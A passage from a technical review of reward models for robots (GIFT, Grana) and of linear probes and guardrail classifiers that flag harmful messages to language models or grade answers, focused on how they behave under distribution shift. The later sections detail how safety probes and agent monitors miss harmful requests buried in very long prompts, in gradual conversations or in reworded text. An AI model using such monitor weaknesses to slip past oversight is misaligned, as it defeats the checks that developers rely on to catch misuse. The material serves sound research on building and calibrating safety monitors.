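In simulation, the researchers tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward picked the motion the simulated person preferred, not how often a robot succeeded. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by the similarity of their pictures, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. The last comparison is the most informative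 because it isolates the value of the intent. Picture and text matching confused paintbrushes with broomsticks and toothbrushes, and a diamond ring with a paper one. Using the test answers to choose the best similarity threshold did not fix this.

The hardware test used a Franka arm, and intents were inferred from demonstrations on that arm. For two tasks, each method scored sets of four motions the arm could carry out, with a different new object in each motion. GIFT favoured the clay when the person wanted art supplies and the iPhone when the person wanted valuables put away. This shows that the ranking carries over to real demonstrations, but does not measure how often the arm completes a task.

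Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error from matching. If K is the similarity between a new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L is how fast the reward can change with dissimilarity, then

|reward after matching − reward without matching| ≤ L Σ(1 − K)

where the sum runs over the steps of the motion. The limit offers little protection in practice. It compares the result with the old reward applied directly to the new object, which may be meaningless, and not with what the person wants. The language model also supplies K as a plain yes or no, so a confident wrong match has K = 1 and a supposed error of zero.

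GIFT's main weakness is that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly. GIFT also cannot abstain when uncertainty is high. In tests, it received clean names for every object, which a camera may not provide. Two new objects that both match the paintbrush get identical scores in the same position, so the reward cannot capture a preference between them.

### A progress score moved to a second robot

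Grana, introduced by Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, watches camera footage and estimates how much of a job a robot has finished. It receives a list of K subtasks in words, picks the one in progress and estimates how far along it is:

progress = (completed subtasks + progress within the current one) / K

Halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks, progress is 6.5/9, or 72%. If the robot drops the screw it is inserting, progress falls only to 6/9, because the first six subtasks are still complete.

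In some experiments the robot's reward is the change in progress from one step to the next. Writing P for progress, this change equals

P(s′) − P(s) = (1 − γ)P(s′) + [γP(s′) − P(s)]

The term in brackets is potential-based shaping, so over a long run it does not alter the best behaviour. The rest is a small reward proportional to the robot's progress. Neither part refers to motor commands, so the reward has the form that Fu and colleagues recommend for new dynamics. A second arm may need different movements to insert the screw, but inserting it earns the same reward. However, the footage looks different with another arm in it, and Grana has to learn to interpret it.

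To do this, the researchers leave the original weights of a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model unchanged, including the part that processes images. They train small matrices added to its language layers, a network that combines video frames over time, and the output layer that estimates progress. These parts had already been trained on 200 mostly short tasks. To label a video, people mark where subtasks end and where the robot falters or loses progress, and a program turns the marks into a progress curve. This took annotators 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for entering progress scores by hand.

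In the cross-robot test, Grana and three other reward functions had learned to score a YAM robot assembling a model airplane. Each then received ten labelled recordings of a Tianji robot doing the same job. On 30 further Tianji recordings, Grana's typical error was 0.452 subtasks out of nine, or about 5% of the job. RoboMeter had the next lowest error, at 0.556 subtasks, and the other two had errors of 0.919 and 1.167.

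The recordings are real, but the test measures only agreement with the constructed progress curves. It also doesn't measure how much Grana carried over from the first robot, because no version learned from the ten Tianji recordings without the YAM training. In airplane tests that kept the same robot, the error with 15 recordings was 0.308 with the 200-task pretraining and 0.382 without it. Experience from other tasks therefore helps, and may account for part of Grana's lead on the Tianji.

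Another experiment shows that picking the right subtask is the part of the score that transfers poorly to a new task. On a model car for which Grana had no labelled recordings, it picked the right subtask 69% of the time and its error was 1.380 subtasks. When GPT-6 picked the subtasks instead, with 87% accuracy, and Grana estimated progress within them, the error fell to 0.494. With 15 labelled recordings of the car, Grana picked the right subtask 95% of the time and no longer needed GPT-6 to pick subtasks.

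Separate trials tested Grana's scores on robots, but none moved an adapted scorer to a different robot. The researchers used the scores to train policies by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate, and to choose among futures predicted by the policy's own model.

| Task | Use of the scores | Successes with Grana | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
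| Inserting a star | Reinforcement learning | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 with the best rival scores |
| Moving tubes to a rack | Reinforcement learning | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 with the best rival scores |
| Airplane, second round | Weighted imitation | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 without weights |
| Car, second round | Weighted imitation | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 without weights |
| Tractor | Planning | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 without planning |

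The first four differences all favour Grana, but each rests on three successes and could be chance. The tractor difference is too large to be chance. However, the comparison policy did no planning, so some of the gain may come from considering several futures rather than from Grana's way of scoring them. Across four reward models, lower progress error on unfamiliar tasks went with equal or higher success in the two reinforcement learning tasks. Grana's lower error on the Tianji is therefore a reasonable basis for trying it there first, but finding out whether the robot builds more airplanes would require training or guiding a policy with Grana's scores on the Tianji.

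## Safety classifiers and grading probes on new traffic

Grana leaves most of a large pretrained model unchanged and trains small parts around it. A probe is a simpler version of this design. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on the internal features of a frozen language model. AI developers use probes to estimate whether a message is harmful, and researchers use them to grade answers against a criterion.

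To fit a linear probe, a developer runs labelled messages through the language model, records the list of numbers h(x) that one layer computes for each message x, and fits

P(harmful | x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

The fit changes only w and b. The formula is the same as for a risk model, with thousands of internal features in place of age and blood pressure. The language model already computes h(x) when it processes the message, so a probe adds very little computation. Guardrail models, another kind of safety classifier, are separate language models that classify the message, which takes more computation.

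### A flag means less when harm is rare

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). How often a flag is right depends on how common harmful messages are:

| Per million messages | 10% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90,000 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 |
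| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 8% |

If only the prevalence changes, a new intercept corrects the classifier, as it does a risk model. A drop in prevalence from 10% to 0.1% divides every message's odds of being harmful by 111, so a message with a 99% probability of harm in the first setting has a 47% probability in the second. The new intercept doesn't change how the classifier ranks messages, though. For 91% of flags to be right again at the same sensitivity, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless messages, instead of one in 100.

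In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to a Google language model. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short harmful requests and flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 12% of the requests it flagged would actually be harmful. When choosing thresholds, the researchers gave the false-flag rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. At that same proportion of harmful requests, this weighting makes one missed attack count as much as 100 false flags.

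### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

Labelling a random sample is an inefficient way to measure prevalence when only one message in 1,000 is harmful. Two methods estimate prevalence from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled messages.

The method of Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, needs only the share of messages that the classifier flags. If π is the unknown prevalence, then

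share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The developer measures sensitivity and specificity on labelled source data and solves for π. For the classifier above,

π = (share flagged − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)

If the classifier flags 1.9% of the new traffic, the estimated prevalence is 1.0%. With more than two classes, the developer solves for the prevalences by inverting a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict for each true class. The classifier must flag harmful and harmless messages at different rates, but it doesn't have to be calibrated or even very accurate. The source data must also include every class that occurs in the target.

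The other method uses the probabilities themselves. It comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and has these steps:

1. Start with the source prevalence, π_S, as the estimate π.
2. Multiply each message's odds by [π / (1 − π)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)] and convert them to probabilities.
3. Take the average of these probabilities as the new π.
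4. Repeat from step 2 until π stops changing.

Suppose half of the source messages are harmful and the classifier gives every message a probability of either 90% or 10%. In the new traffic, 26% of messages get the higher value. The average probability is at first 30.8%, and later rounds give 24.3%, 21.9% and 20.8%, approaching 20%. Inverting the confusion matrix gives the same answer, (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%.

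The two methods disagree when the classifier is miscalibrated. If it outputs 99% and 1% for the same messages, the iterative estimate settles at 25.5%, while the confusion-matrix estimate stays at 20%. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore recalibrate the classifier on held-out source data before using the iterative method. In their experiments on image data, rescaling the scores by one common factor often left the average prediction wrong, and adding an intercept for each class corrected it. With two classes, this is recalibration with an intercept and a slope. The recalibrated iterative method beat methods based on the confusion matrix. Alexandari et al. also prove that the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where the iterations could get stuck.

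### When the estimates fail

Rare harm makes both the sample size and the assumptions more demanding. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of their estimated ratios of new to old prevalence by

(C/s²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled source messages, m is the number of unlabelled target messages, k is the number of classes, w is the list of true ratios and C is a constant. The value s shrinks to zero as the classifier loses its ability to tell the classes apart. More unlabelled traffic reduces only the term with m. If a developer measures the 1% false-flag rate on 10,000 harmless messages, the measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That alone adds an error of about 0.11 percentage points to the estimated prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, this error is as large as the prevalence itself.

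Both methods also assume that only the prevalence changes. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, but the new users write about subjects unfamiliar to the classifier and specificity falls from 99% to 98%. The classifier then flags 2.1% of messages, and the formula gives a prevalence of 1.2%, about twelve times too high. If specificity rises to 99.5% instead, the estimate is negative. If sensitivity falls, the classifier flags fewer harmful messages, and the developer would conclude that there was less harm than there was.

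The iterative method also requires a reasonably accurate classifier, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). Good published results are weak evidence of how prevalence estimators perform under mixed shifts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports that researchers have mostly tested these estimators under prevalence shift, where the assumption holds. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) made the same criticism of tests of the confusion-matrix method.

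Reviewing a few hundred random flagged messages is a good check because it measures the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying that share by the share of all messages that are flagged gives the proportion of traffic that is both harmful and caught. To measure how much harm the classifier misses, reviewers also need to read unflagged messages, preferably with extra sampling just below the threshold.

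### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes in seven language models to harmful requests from one collection and ordinary instructions from another. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out messages from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two new collections. They correctly passed 79–95% of ordinary instructions from a new source.

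Each of the new test sets contains only one class, so these figures measure errors at a fixed threshold, not how well the probes rank messages. If all new messages score lower, a probe can miss most harmful ones while still ranking them above harmless ones.

But a new threshold would probably not have been enough. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly passed only 8–37% of these harmless versions. Simple classifiers based on word counts also did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Both results suggest the probes had learned how the harmful requests in their training data were phrased.

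Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this shortcut less useful by training on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On types of prompt left out of the fitting, probes for four language models had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, the probes' AUROCs fell to 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier's to 0.64.

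At their default probability threshold of 0.5, the same probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. They flagged 0–3% of everyday instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A classifier's specificity therefore depends on which harmless messages people send. Suppose a news story about a data breach leads people to ask alarming but harmless questions, which make up 3% of traffic, and the classifier flags 35% of them. The share of messages flagged rises by about one percentage point, and the confusion-matrix method counts the increase as harm.

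A threshold chosen on one data set also worked poorly on the other. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting may explain part of this drop. The 90% threshold must have been stricter than the default, because it caught fewer toxic prompts. This would happen if Tsatsos set it on the same 450 prompts used to fit the probe, since a probe with thousands of weights gives overconfident scores on the prompts it was fitted to. A developer should choose the threshold on messages the probe was not fitted to, ideally from the new traffic.

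### Keeping a probe when the language model changes

A probe's inputs also change when the developer replaces the underlying language model. Tsatsos fitted each probe on a base model and applied it, without refitting, to two successors: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's worked solutions. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

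The successors' features had still moved. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in feature space had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If a rotation of 30 degrees were the only change and each class formed a round cloud, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between the classes. On the reasoning models, it kept 88–98%, more than expected from the angles alone. A probe's score changes only when features move along its weight vector, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score.

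The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On the reasoning models, the old probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42% on the base models. A developer who keeps a probe after such an update should recheck its threshold, as hospitals need local thresholds for a sepsis alert.

### Longer messages and conversations

Kramár and colleagues fitted most of their probes on short messages and conversations, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives percentages at thresholds they had chosen on short messages.

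| Probe | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long requests missed | Harmful conversations missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also fitted on long requests | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 |

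The linear probe in the first row averages its scores for all tokens, so a short request in a very long prompt has almost no influence on the result. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it had the same problem until it was trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the training resources. The selected probe, in the fourth row, performs nearly as well without any long training data. It uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, which requires no labels from the new setting.

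Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. In the last row, the probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long requests and 1.0% of short ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that a monitor checks repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of raising at least one.

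Most of the probes still had difficulty with conversations, although all of them had been fitted on data that included conversations. The test conversations became harmful gradually, so a probe had to combine information from several turns. The linear probe in the last row missed the fewest harmful conversations, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

Gao also calculates how much data a developer needs to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it when 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 cases. Lowering the limit from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement to 2,995 cases. The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same distribution. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds set for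 a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 18.7–20.0% on new cases, even though the monitors ranked cases well.

### New languages, subjects and rules

Guardrail models face similar shifts. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, finds that every family of guardrail models scores highest in English, where one model reached an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of harmful cases caught. *CREST* (2025) proposes a way to cover 100 languages with one guardrail. It groups similar languages and trains the guardrail on translations into 13 widely used ones, with one or two from each group. The translated messages keep their original labels, which relies on the assumption that a message is equally harmful in every language.

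Performance also varies by subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models on eight subjects and found that they clearly specialised. Two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian did consistently well in human resources, finance and education, which use formal language. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 20.7 on one part of the benchmark and zero on another. An average over all subjects would hide these differences from a company whose users mostly ask about one subject.

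Revising the content rules is a concept shift, because it can change whether the same message is allowed. A probe with fixed weights cannot apply the new rules until someone relabels examples and refits it. A guardrail model can receive the rules as text along with the content, but it may not follow them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on images under different policies and found that they could often detect risky content but did not consistently change their verdict when the policy changed. To test for this problem, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes training a guardrail under one of five policies and evaluating it under policies it has not seen.

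### A grading probe moved from science to medicine

A probe can also receive its rules as text. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen language model with 1.7 billion parameters a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, such as whether the answer states the correct formula. A linear probe on the features of the last token then estimated the probability that the answer met the criterion. The answer's score was a weighted sum of these probabilities across the rubric. Because the criterion is part of the input, the probe can grade by a new rubric without new weights.

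The researchers fitted one probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, using 350 questions for fitting and 50 for choosing the layer and threshold. They tested both on 100 questions from each field. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria the answers met and one for criteria they failed.

| Measure | Science probe on medicine | Medical probe on medicine | Medical probe on science | Science probe on science |
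|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.702 | 0.754 |
| Average error in answer score | 0.091 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 0.187 |
| Correlation with reference scores | 0.789 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.720 |

Without any medical labels, the science probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.718, 0.064 below the probe fitted on medicine. But it predicted the total scores of medical answers better than the medical probe did, with a smaller average error and a higher correlation. Errors on individual criteria may have cancelled out in the totals, or the medical probe may have made its errors on criteria with large weights. Which probe is better therefore depends on whether the developer wants to know which criteria an answer fails or how good it is overall. The test is small, and Xie and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the transfer results.

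GPT-4o supplied the labels for both fields, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with doctors or scientists. If GPT-4o misjudges medical criteria, the medical probe learns the same mistakes, and the table counts them as correct. The researchers compared GPT-4o with a human grader on a separate, general set of questions and found 91% weighted agreement. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

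A new source of answers also lowered accuracy. An unchanged probe scored 0.835 on its original test set but 0.741 on science answers from two language models that had not written any of the training answers. The probe was still much better than asking the same small model to write out its verdicts, which scored 0.394 on the new answers.

Refitting is cheap when another model supplies the labels. In science, a probe's macro-F1 was 0.767 when fitted on 50 questions, 0.805 on 100 and 0.834 on 1,000. Labeling 500 answers with GPT-4o cost about $2.43. A developer who trusts these labels has little reason to use the science probe unchanged in medicine. The transferred probe is a more useful starting point when doctors must supply the labels.

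A probe that was slightly more accurate on fixed answers worked less well as a reward for training. Xie and colleagues used probes on models of different sizes as rewards for the same policy. The probe on the 1.7B model raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the more accurate probe on an 8B model raised it only to 0.506. In a sample of answers from late in training, the probe on the 8B model scored every answer above 0.95, which left almost no differences in reward for the policy to learn from.

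### Which layers to refit

Probes keep every layer of the language model fixed, but developers can also refit some or all of them. Three studies from 2022, when models were much smaller, examined this choice. Kirichenko and colleagues' *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) takes a network that relies on a misleading clue, keeps its features, and refits only the last layer on a small data set with equal numbers from each group. For a safety classifier that flags alarming words, the four groups would be harmful and harmless messages with and without such words. The words then no longer predict the label, so the new last layer should rely on them less.

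*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can raise accuracy for the group where the model is least accurate, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Refitting every layer can add information that the frozen features lack, but it may also damage useful features. Kumar and colleagues explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Training changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. The last layer adapts to the changed features and then fits unfamiliar inputs poorly. When the new data differed greatly from the training data, refitting only the last layer could therefore give better results than refitting everything. They propose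 fitting the last layer first and then training the whole network. The features then need to change less, and accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

The best layers to refit also depend on the shift. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared different choices of layers on seven tasks with three types of shift. Refitting a well-chosen subset of layers matched or beat the usual approaches. For corrupted images, refitting only the first few layers worked best. A plausible reason is that early layers can learn to compensate for blur or noise, so later layers receive roughly the features they were trained on.

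Newer results on language models mostly favour freezing the features. Xie and colleagues trained four language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict rubric verdicts and then fitted new probes on them. On both data sets they tested, this training improved the probes on the smallest model, by only 0.003 and 0.018, and made the probes on the three larger models slightly worse. As in the GRAM experiments with reward models, the effect of freezing seems to depend on model size.

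These results support fitting a new probe on target labels before changing the language model. If the probe still does poorly with more labels, the next step is to try a probe on another layer, which also leaves the model unchanged. Xie and colleagues found that many middle and late layers worked about equally well. They did not compare refitting early layers with refitting late ones, so their experiments cannot show whether Lee and colleagues' result for corrupted images also holds for similar changes in text, such as a language with an unfamiliar script.
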